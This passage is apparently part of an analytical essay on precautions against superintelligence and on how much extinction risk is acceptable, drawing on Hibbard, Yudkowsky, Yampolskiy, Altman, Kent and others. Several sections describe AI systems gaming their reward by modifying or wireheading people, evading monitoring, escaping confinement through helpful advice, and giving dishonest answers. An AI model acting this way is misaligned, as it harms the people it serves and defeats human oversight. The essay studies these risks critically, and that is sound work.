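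Hibbard's reward still depended on signs of happiness, which a machine might produce without making anyone happy. In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on the SL4 mailing list that a drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would meet the machine's goal. He argued that the machine would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins.

Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent machine would form a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, who loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, and whose simple values grow richer as it learns. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The comparison assumes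 that the machine would grow up as people do, but a child probably has many other instincts that shape its affections, while Hibbard's machine would have only the reward.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a draft book chapter, asking whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused him of preferring drama to reason. He argued that a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley from a human face, since even simple neural networks could learn to do that.

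In a later post on LessWrong, Yudkowsky replied that telling two pictures apart is easier than deciding which of them counts as a smile. People teach a machine to decide by labelling examples, but many different ways of classifying the unlabelled cases fit those labels. A black-and-white picture of nine pixels, for instance, can take 512 forms. If people label 500 of them, there are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to classify the remaining twelve. Yudkowsky's own example has 65,536 pixels, so people could label only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. The machine would have to generalise from those labels to classify the rest, and it may not do so as its teachers intended.

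Face-recognition programs often generalise much as people do, so Hibbard had a fair point about recognition. But a machine that knew exactly what people call a smile could still be dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that while the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it was powerful enough, it could wire a person's face into a permanent smile and start making copies.

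Hibbard had already changed the design by then. In a 2004 paper he added a layer in which people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness, and in June 2006 he withdrew the claim that recognition of emotions should be permanent. Yudkowsky thought the new layer had the same weakness, because a powerful machine could manufacture things that resembled programmers saying yes.

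In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that the machine he had proposed would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. If honest help raises a person's satisfaction from six to eight out of ten, and brain surgery raises it to ten, the machine will choose the surgery. This was not the error Yudkowsky had accused him of. Hibbard still thought the argument about smiling faces was wrong, but said his admission had made it moot.

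His own objection is stronger because the machine in it correctly identifies who is human and who is satisfied, so better recognition would not help. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), Yampolskiy discussed a related problem called wireheading, in which a machine takes direct control of its own reward and so no longer needs to satisfy anyone. He considered the problem unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

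### Regulating the builders

Hibbard intended his 2001 column mainly to address the political problem that owners might give their machines selfish goals. He thought voters would support a law requiring machines to love all humans, as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

Yudkowsky expected any rules Congress adopted to be unworkable. In the May 2003 discussion, he challenged supporters of regulation to name one enforceable rule that would help, and Hibbard drafted one. It applied to any machine that learns and can perform a minimum number of operations per second, perhaps 10¹⁵. Human happiness would have to be the machine's only initial reward. Applications that posed no danger could get exemptions after inspection.

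He described two ways of enforcing the rule. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could develop such machines. Chips with more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the permitted power would go only to inspected computing centres, or stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. The police would recruit informers, and an international body would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. The milder version would also license private projects. Inspectors would join the design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the machine complied.

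The inspection system has held up better than the rule. It relies on large projects being hard to hide, because they need many experts and huge computing centres. But the limit on computing power soon became outdated. Hibbard expected chips to level off at about 10¹² operations per second, whereas a single advanced AI chip can now perform roughly 10¹⁵, his limit for a whole machine, at low precision.

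The required goal was a more serious mistake. If Congress had passed the rule in 2003, every powerful learning machine would have had to use a reward whose inventor later judged it dangerous. A regulator who requires a particular design has to be right about that design. Requiring proof of safety instead avoids this problem, but if builders can't supply the proof, the rule becomes a ban.

Hibbard still supported regulation in about 2015, when Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, interviewed him for *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He noted that Americans need a licence for explosives and thought it would be absurd to leave the development of superhuman AI unregulated. But he now worried about the details of regulation. The American banking act of 1933 was 37 pages long, while the 2010 bill was 848 pages, and lawyers for the groups it affected had helped to draft it. He expected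 AI companies to have even more at stake, and feared that AI systems could help their lawyers write complicated rules and then argue about what they meant. He thought the best defence was a public that understood the issue.

### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed a more drastic precaution in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He wanted people to give up intelligent machines, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three could copy themselves and escape human control. According to Hibbard, Joy himself was pessimistic about a ban on these technologies because people would want their benefits.

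Relinquishment requires less knowledge than the other proposals, because nobody has to define friendliness or predict how a machine will interpret its reward. If people keep to it, they fulfil the duty of precaution by not building superintelligence.

A refusal to build is hard to sustain. In the 2003 discussion, Hibbard argued that people would struggle to agree on when to stop a technology that kept creating wealth and relieving them of work. He also thought that outlaws would build the machines anyway, and that only a worldwide halt to technological progress could prevent this.

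The second objection also applies to Hibbard's own proposal, since an outlaw who can defy a ban can also defy a regulation. He replied that outlaws would be at a disadvantage because they would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could have a gigantic budget and finish first. But the need to hide would also make a ban easier to enforce. Only regulation has the added advantage of a government project, and that project makes people safer only if its own machine is safe. The choice between regulation and relinquishment therefore depends partly on whether anybody knows how to build a safe machine, and in 2003 Hibbard thought he did.

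### Safety engineering and review boards

In about 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox argued in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that rules of behaviour are useless for controlling a machine that can outwit the people who wrote them. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) they meant machines of roughly human ability or above.

Yampolskiy and Fox rejected the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that people need not care much what robots want as long as both obey the same laws and trade with each other. They agreed that this might work while the robots' abilities were close to human, but argued that a far more powerful machine could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would need nothing that people could offer in trade.

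Their alternative was a science of safety engineering. The machine would need goals that are good for people and that survive thousands of rounds of self-improvement. Ideally, each generation would supply a proof that it and its next upgrade were safe, and outsiders could check that proof.

Like Bostrom, Yampolskiy and Fox expected a machine to protect its goals. They borrowed the example of Gandhi, who would not knowingly take a pill that made him want to kill people. But he might take it if the bottle were mislabeled, and a machine that rewrites its own code could likewise change its goals by accident. A proof of safety is meant to rule this out, but they admitted that nobody knew how to produce one. The number of errors grows with a system's complexity, and a single bug could void the guarantee. They also saw an obstacle in Löb's theorem, a result in logic which they took to imply that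 a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound. A machine might therefore be unable to prove that it or its successor is safe.

They thought confinement might be useful as a stopgap if people asked only "safe questions". Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, one of which will work, and each takes three years to develop and test. If he chose which to try first at random, he would need four and a half years on average to find the one that works. If he asked a machine that knew the answer, an honest reply would reduce this to three years and a dishonest one could increase it to six. The machine could waste three years, but it could not slip in a harmful cure of its own, because a human developed both. The drawback is that people must already have done most of the work.

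Yampolskiy and Fox concluded that AGI research without careful safety design in advance is unethical. They proposed boards of experts to judge whether each research proposal might lead to AGI. If so, the board could impose anything from supervision or funding limits to a complete ban. They modeled this on the boards that have overseen university experiments on people since the 1970s, and on the Asilomar conference of 1975. At Asilomar, biologists drew up rules for work with recombinant DNA, including a ban on certain dangerous experiments. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that scientists had largely kept to those rules for decades, despite the temptation to gain an advantage by breaking them.

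The boards would have to recognise dangerous research early. Yampolskiy and Fox gave spellchecking as an example of narrow AI, which does only one kind of task and needs no restriction. But developers build today's general models by training them to predict the next piece of text, which a board might once have considered almost as harmless as spellchecking. University boards also don't oversee the private companies that now build the largest models.

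Google promised to set up an ethics board as part of its 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind, according to press reports at the time. In his interview with MIRI, Hibbard called Google's panel on AI ethics an encouraging sign. But Google did not publish the board's membership or decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether it had ever changed or stopped any work. In 2021 newspapers reported that DeepMind had sought more independence from Google for years without success. A secret board may give a company good advice, but it cannot meet the company's burden of proof, because the people at risk cannot examine its reasons.

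### Altman's rules for the first machine

Sam Altman joined the calls for regulation in early March 2015, as Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported. He was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and he helped found OpenAI nine months later. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

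In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman wanted governments to look for groups building superhuman machines and to require companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, development might have to happen on computers with no network connection. A person might have to approve each round of self-improvement, and outsiders might have to review parts of the code. He doubted that these safeguards would prevent more than accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. He also wanted generous funding for safety research and a longer-term plan for living with superhuman machines.

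Altman proposed three operating rules for the first superhuman machine. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It must detect other such machines under development but take no further action. Apart from that detection, it must have no effect on the world.

Taken literally, these rules would let the machine do very little. It could not stop a dangerous rival, or cure a disease, since a cure would affect the world. It might not even be allowed to warn anyone about a rival. Such a machine might be fairly safe, but few investors would pay for it, and the rules don't cover how the second machine should behave. Someone would also have to define "indirect harm" and "effect" precisely enough for a machine to follow, and simpler rules failed because of the same problem.

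"We currently don't know how to implement any of this," Altman wrote, and he called for research to begin immediately. If he was right about both the threat and the lack of a solution, the duty of precaution would forbid anyone to build superintelligence until the research had succeeded. Altman instead wanted rules that would protect people "while producing minimal drag on innovation", and he hoped that regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". He thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts, so the future leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic knew in 2015 that the necessary safeguards did not exist.

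### How a survey judged the proposals

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, sorted the proposals published by then according to how they were meant to provide safety. Societal proposals, such as regulation, change what people do. External constraints, such as confinement, limit what a machine can do. Internal designs, such as Bostrom's friendly goal, are meant to make a machine safe because of how it works.

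For the medium term, they thought the most promising proposals were regulation, merging people with machines, confinement, machines that only answer questions, and "motivational weaknesses" that make a machine easier to control. For the long term, they preferred value learning, in which a machine learns what people value, and designs that resemble the human mind. They did not list relinquishment for either period.

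Sotala and Yampolskiy called their choices "promising", which is a much weaker judgement than "adequate". They said that they had no final answers and offered the choices as starting points for research. Most of the medium-term measures could at best control machines until people found something better. Value learning also has to avoid the mistake Hibbard admitted in 2012. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a machine meant to satisfy human preferences might modify people's brains to give them preferences that are easier to satisfy.

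The table compares the main precautions that people proposed between 1959 and 2015.

| Author | Precaution | What it assumes | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1959) | Give the machine the aim of serving people | The aim stays the same as the machine learns | Builders may choose the wrong aim, or the machine may lose the right one |
| Wiener (1960) | Keep people's understanding level with the machine's performance | Builders will hold performance back | He proposed no rule to make them do so |
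| Good (1962) | Put a single machine under the United Nations | People can control a machine more capable than they are | Nothing could oppose the machine if control failed |
| Good (1965) | Ask a docile machine how to control it | The machine is already honest | People can't tell an honest answer from a dishonest one |
| Joy (2000) | Relinquish the technology | Everyone will keep to a ban | The benefits are tempting, and outlaws may build in secret |
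| Yudkowsky (2001) | Make Friendliness the top goal and let the machine correct its errors | Programmers can write goals into the machine | Builders can't write or read the goals of a trained model |
| Hibbard (2001) | Reward machines for human happiness and require this by law | The machine will make people happy in ways they would want | The machine could modify people so that they are easier to satisfy |
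| Bostrom (2003) | Give the machine a friendly top goal, which it will then protect | Designers can specify the goal correctly | The machine would protect a mistaken goal just as firmly |
| Chalmers (2010) | Confine early systems to virtual worlds | People can study a machine without its influencing them | As Vinge argued, it could escape by giving helpful advice |
| Yampolskiy and Fox (about 2012) | Prove that the machine's goals are stable, and let boards restrict research | Such proofs are possible, and boards can spot dangerous work early | Nobody can produce the proofs, and harmless-looking research may lead to AGI |
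| DeepMind and Google (2014) | Set up an ethics board inside the company | The board can restrain the company | Outsiders can't check what it does |
| Altman (2015) | Regulate development and give the first machine strict operating rules | Researchers will find a way to implement the rules in time | Nobody knew how, and a machine with no effect on the world has little use |

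## How small the risk must be, and who may accept it

Even the best precautions proposed by 2015 would have left some risk of extinction. Builders who want to go ahead therefore need to know how much risk is acceptable. They also need somebody's permission to impose it, since almost none of the people at risk are builders.

The permitted risk can't be zero. Häggström would let a taxi driver try a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal accident, because he runs a far larger risk whenever he crosses a street. A rule that demanded zero risk would even forbid people to leave superintelligence unbuilt, since there is some tiny chance that only a superintelligence could save them from an asteroid. No choice would satisfy the rule, so it couldn't guide anyone.

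### Expected deaths

Even with a limit of one in a million, the chance of killing eight billion people could amount to 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. If a million planets like Earth each took this risk, about one would lose its whole population, which averages to 8,000 deaths per planet.

He does not treat such averages as decisive, and a puzzle called Pascal's mugging shows what can go wrong with them. Philosophers adapted it from the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should live as believers because even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs anything they give up on earth. In the puzzle, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to kill a quadrillion people in another universe by magic if you refuse. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he can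 do it. That still makes 1,000 expected deaths, so by this calculation you should hand over the wallet, and if you hesitate, he can raise the expected deaths by threatening more people.

Counting future people can cause the same problem. Bostrom cautiously estimates that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If they count, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Some of his other estimates, which assume that humanity settles other galaxies, are so large that even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives, and nobody could then justify even an everyday act such as crossing a street.

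Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why taking small risks seriously need not forbid everything. Nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, and it seems just as likely that not dropping it would, so the two imaginary losses cancel out. They don't cancel if only one side has a plausible mechanism. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a simpler reply to the mugging objection: the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. People buy insurance against losses less likely than even the superforecasters' 0.38%.

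### The Faust parameter and repeated risks

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, gave a much higher limit than one in a million. He said he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter", after the legendary scholar who trades his soul for knowledge.

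Häggström uses the term slightly differently, to mean the risk of extinction above which a person would want AI development to stop. He also gives a different reason for Aaronson's figure, which is that advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Accepting a 2% risk to escape a larger one may reduce the total risk, which would increase if the 2% were accepted for the sake of knowledge.

Some readers mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of how dangerous AI is. When a fellow blogger pressed him for an estimate, he again gave about 2%, this time for the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured proceeding with "extreme caution". The first commenter asked how that differed from regular caution. Aaronson later joked in *On being wrong about AI* that he had taken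 the geometric mean of the estimates that his most worried friends (about 50%) and his other friends (about 0.1%) would consider sane. That mean is roughly 2%, but an estimate reached that way can't support a decision about everyone's lives.

A Faust parameter is a preference, so it needs no evidence, but the bet covers other people. Aaronson may accept a 2% risk to his own life if he likes, but the same risk to all of humanity means 160 million deaths on average, and most people don't share his curiosity about humanity's greatest questions.

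Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If Altman could accept a 2% risk for GPT-5, he could accept it again for GPT-6, and his rivals could do the same for each of their models. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 50% after 35 releases. Four companies that each released a model every four months would reach 35 releases in about three years.

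| Risk per release | Releases until extinction is more likely than survival | Chance of surviving 100 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 13% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% |
| One in a million | 693,147 | 99.99% |

These figures are too high if the releases share a single risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance that present training methods always produce lethal machines, and a 98% chance that they never do. Then a hundred releases carry the same 2% risk as one. The risks are probably partly shared and partly independent, but later models will also be more capable, which may make each release riskier than the one before.

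A limit on the risk of the whole undertaking would avoid this problem. Keeping the total at 2% over 35 independent releases would require each release to carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. But several companies would share this limit, so none of them could tell from its own models alone whether their combined risk was within it.

### The limit for the first atomic test

The Manhattan Project may have set a limit of this kind before Trinity, the first atomic test. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. In an interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, remembered that Robert Oppenheimer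 was worried enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculation and found that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely".

A fire spreads only if each burning patch heats the next one enough to light it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied this test to the atmosphere in a 1946 report. They compared the energy produced by fusing nitrogen with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, most of which would escape because air is transparent. As a precaution, they assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than they had reason to think. The losses still exceeded the gains, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that only bombs much larger than those under consideration could reach the most dangerous temperatures. They still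 worried that the air might burn in some more complicated way they had not considered, which was one reason they wanted more research.

The report contains no probability of catastrophe. The famous number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she wrote that Compton had decided to proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. In both versions, the calculated risk was slightly below the limit and the test went ahead. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

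Probably nobody ever calculated such a figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find nothing in the 1946 report from which to derive one. Bethe had written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton, but when Kent, a Cambridge physicist, asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected a published story that made him look as if he had gambled with the future of humanity.

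Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Anyone who held that view would have insisted on proof that the atmosphere could not ignite, rather than settling for three chances in a million. Whichever version is right, the people whose lives were at stake did not know about the limit and had no say in it.

### The collider debate

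Physicists faced the question again in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that the machine would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the usual kinds. If a negatively charged strangelet formed and survived, it could attract ordinary nuclei, turn them into more strange matter and keep growing until it consumed the Earth. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the report on the danger concluded that theory "firmly excluded" such a catastrophe.

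The Brookhaven panel also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. From this the panel calculated upper limits on the risk of running the collider for ten years. They ranged from two in 100 billion to one in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were. A group at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, used the rate at which stars explode to calculate a main limit of one in 50 million.

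Kent turned these limits into expected deaths. With six billion people alive, a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a one-in-100,000 chance to 60,000. He stressed that these were upper limits and that the true risk was zero if current theory was right. But an upper limit is reassuring only if people would still go ahead knowing the risk was that high. He thought it clear that the collider would not have received political approval if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. Because people are normally averse to risking very large losses, he argued, a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

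Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. The multiplication would be suspect if the stakes could grow without limit, as they do in Pascal's mugging. But Kent counted only people who were alive at the time, which is a fixed number.

The physicists also made elementary mistakes about risk. The CERN group wrote that its main result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But that result only limited the risk of destroying the Earth to one in 50 million per decade, and a risk of that size compounds to about 63% over 500 million years. The Brookhaven panel at first described a risk limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, it removed the phrase and stopped saying what level of risk would be acceptable. As Kent understood it, the American government had by then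 authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to ask for approval again.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A low estimate can also be wrong because of a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability people need is

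P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so you think there is only one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, you put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand too. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

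Extremely small risk estimates are less informative than they look. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on catastrophic risks. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number, so people can learn from it how confident the physicist was in his reasoning, but very little about the risk.

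Arguments probably go wrong more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in the top journals. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1 or 2% of the drug administrations that researchers have checked. The CERN group's paper on strangelets needed about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one.

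A calculation can be wrong, and so can the model or theory behind it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 weapons designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had left an important reaction out of their model. Its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because the theory he relied on left out the heat from radioactive decay inside the Earth, which no one yet knew about.

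The safety argument for the Brookhaven collider also had a flaw. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that even if natural collisions destroyed most planets, people would still find themselves on one that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. By then, the collider had been running for five years on the flawed argument.

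Additional arguments reduce the danger if they don't depend on the same assumptions. Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether CERN's Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. The study first argued that any such black hole would evaporate. In case that was wrong, it argued that a black hole that did not evaporate would also keep its electric charge, so we would already know from cosmic rays whether it was harmful. In case stable black holes could be neutral after all, it argued that any able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

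Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. Suppose people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had given a reason to think it was. They recommended that one team try to assess the risk objectively, that another play devil's advocate by trying to show there is a danger, and that the two take turns criticising each other. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, another paper by Kent, contains a similar proposal.

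They admit that their own reasoning could also be mistaken. But even if there were a 90% chance that people should take the original report at face value, the estimate in the first example would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

A safety argument for superintelligence would have much less established science behind it than the collider studies had. Suppose a company calculates that its machine has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% chance of extinction if it is. The risk is then about 1%, or 10,000 times the company's figure. To reduce it substantially, the company would need a more reliable argument, or a second safeguard that would still work if the argument failed. If it only refined its estimate to one in a billion, the risk would still be about 1%.

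The formula also lowers the estimates of people who are nearly certain of disaster, because doubt about an argument reduces a very high estimate just as it raises a very low one. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes extinction 99% likely if it is sound, but there is a 30% chance that it is unsound, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 72%, which is still far too high for anyone to accept.

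### How the limits compare

Regulators have set limits for more ordinary dangers. Britain's radiation-protection board required the yearly risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site to stay below one in 100,000 for the people most exposed, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below one in a million. Kent notes that an accident at such a site would typically kill fewer than ten people. He argues that if society won't accept a yearly one-in-a-million chance of killing about five people, then, to be consistent, it shouldn't accept a yearly chance above about 10⁻¹⁵ of killing six billion.

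Limits for aircraft and reactors are strict as well. Under American guidance for airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per hour of flight. The American nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 per year. This limit is much less strict, but the containment building is supposed to protect the public even if the core melts. A misaligned superintelligence might have no equivalent of the containment building.

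Some people involved in collider policy suggested comparing artificial risks with natural ones. The chance that an asteroid large enough to threaten human survival will hit the Earth may be about one in a billion per year. Under the "asteroid test", people may take any artificial risk smaller than this. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. The fact that many more people die of natural causes would hardly excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

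| Proposed limit on the risk of killing everyone | Size | Average deaths with eight billion people alive |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% in total | 160 million |
| Compton's reported limit for Trinity | Three in a million in total | 24,000 |
| The asteroid test | One in a billion per year | 8 per year |
| Kent's comparison with nuclear waste | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | One every 125,000 years |

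Kent expected some readers to find his limit utopian because it might stop many useful activities. He replied that nobody had yet shown that it would, and that more research before an experiment could often reduce the risk greatly. He also conceded that limits that ignore an activity's benefits may be too strict.

For superintelligence, it hardly matters which of the stricter limits is correct, because the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38% exceeds them all and is more than a thousand times Compton's. Only Aaronson's limit of 2% would allow builders to go ahead on that estimate, and even that limit would rule out building if Hubinger or Irving is right about the risk. So people who disagree about whether to build mostly disagree about how large the risk is, or about whether the gains could justify a risk of 1% or more.

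In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, reject even a 10% chance of extinction as wholly inconsistent with how people manage other risks. They write that society, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, takes stringent measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

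Scher and colleagues propose limits on computing power. Governments would ban any training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor any that uses more than 10²². Inspectors can check how much computing a company has used, whereas nobody can measure the probability of extinction. But no one knows how much computing would produce a dangerous machine, and better methods get more capability from the same amount, so Scher and colleagues set the ban low. It would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training used about four times the permitted amount.

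### Whether anyone can consent for everyone

The people in charge of the collider at Brookhaven chose the scientists who assessed its risks, and those scientists' personal standards determined how much risk the public would face. Kent thought this plainly unsatisfactory. He wanted people to agree on risk limits well before any risky experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it.

A small risk can still wrong the people exposed to it. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025), which is mainly about severe suffering rather than extinction, lists several factors that make it worse to impose a risk: the possible harm is great, the people at risk have not agreed, someone else gets the benefit, and that person also makes the decision. A man who risks your life to make his own fortune wrongs you even if you come to no harm, while an old hermit who swims in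 a dangerous lake wrongs nobody.

Although they would die too, builders of superintelligence resemble the second man more than the hermit, because they make the decision and stand to profit from it. The kind of benefit they offer also matters. Knutsson thinks a driver may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to get an injured person to hospital, but not to give somebody a little more pleasure. Aaronson's exchange looks more like driving for pleasure, unless the answers to humanity's greatest questions would also relieve some serious harm.

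The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though strong enough reasons can override it. The obvious way to respect this right is to ask for consent, as doctors do when they explain the risks of an operation and let the patient refuse. Häggström describes Hansson's objection to extending this practice to large engineering projects. If everyone affected had to agree, each person would have a veto. Even if only one person in a million objected to superintelligence, any one of those 8,000 people could stop it, and the same rule would have stopped the railways. If a majority could overrule the objectors, they would be exposed to the risk without their agreement, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent.

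Even for a project that could kill everyone, giving each person a veto would be too strict. The veto would apply to a risk of one in a trillion as well as to a risk of 10%, so a single eccentric could deny everyone else a machine that was almost certainly safe.

Häggström concludes that builders need collective consent through democratic institutions. This would require voters who understand the risk from AI and elections in which it is a central issue. He could find neither in August 2025. He adds that builders would need such consent even if nobody died, because their success would transform jobs and every other part of society.

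Democratic consent is a better standard than asking nobody, but it has problems. Most of the leading builders are American, and Americans make up only about 4% of the people at risk, so an American election could not authorise the project on behalf of the rest. Voters can normally correct a mistake at the next election, but not one that causes human extinction. Their consent would also not be well informed while expert estimates of the risk range from 0.38% to 50%.

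A majority's power over the minority also has limits. It may decide where to put a nuclear waste site, but not to impose a one-in-ten chance of death on everyone who voted against it. Collective consent could therefore make a small risk permissible, but not a large one.

### Future people

Future people can't vote. The British waste guidelines require that people living at any time in the future receive at least as much protection as people alive now, and Kent agrees that their lives matter equally. He calculates that about 10¹⁷ people would live if humanity survived for another billion years at roughly its present numbers. Counting them as well as the living would multiply the number of lives lost to extinction by ten million and lower his yearly limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²².

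But a leaking waste site harms future people who exist, while extinction prevents them from existing. Kent suggests that this harms both the people who never get to live and those of us who lose our successors, though he concedes that both answers raise difficulties. As a test, he asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, if the planet remained fit for life. People who answer yes seem to place a high value on future lives, because the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same. Knutsson mentions the opposing view that creating happy lives isn't morally important, which implies that the absence of future generations adds little or nothing to the wrong of causing extinction.

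Builders can know they have a duty without settling this disagreement. Häggström now considers the argument from distant generations an impractical detour, because a machine that might soon kill everyone alive is reason enough to act. If future people count, the limit on risk should be even stricter, and people alive today should be more reluctant to accept a risk for them.

### The statement of October 2025

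In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures.

The statement sets no numerical limit, so builders could not meet its conditions by producing a very small number from a doubtful argument. Many of the scientists who had to agree would not work for the builders. Requiring public buy-in also avoids Hansson's dilemma, because it calls for widespread support without giving each person a veto.

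The wording does not, however, define "broad" or "strong", or specify who would decide when the conditions had been met. Scientific consensus can also be mistaken. Physicists were confident that the Brookhaven collider was safe, and they were apparently right, but for five years nobody noticed a flaw in one of their main arguments. A consensus would be more trustworthy if a separate team had first tried hard to find such flaws.

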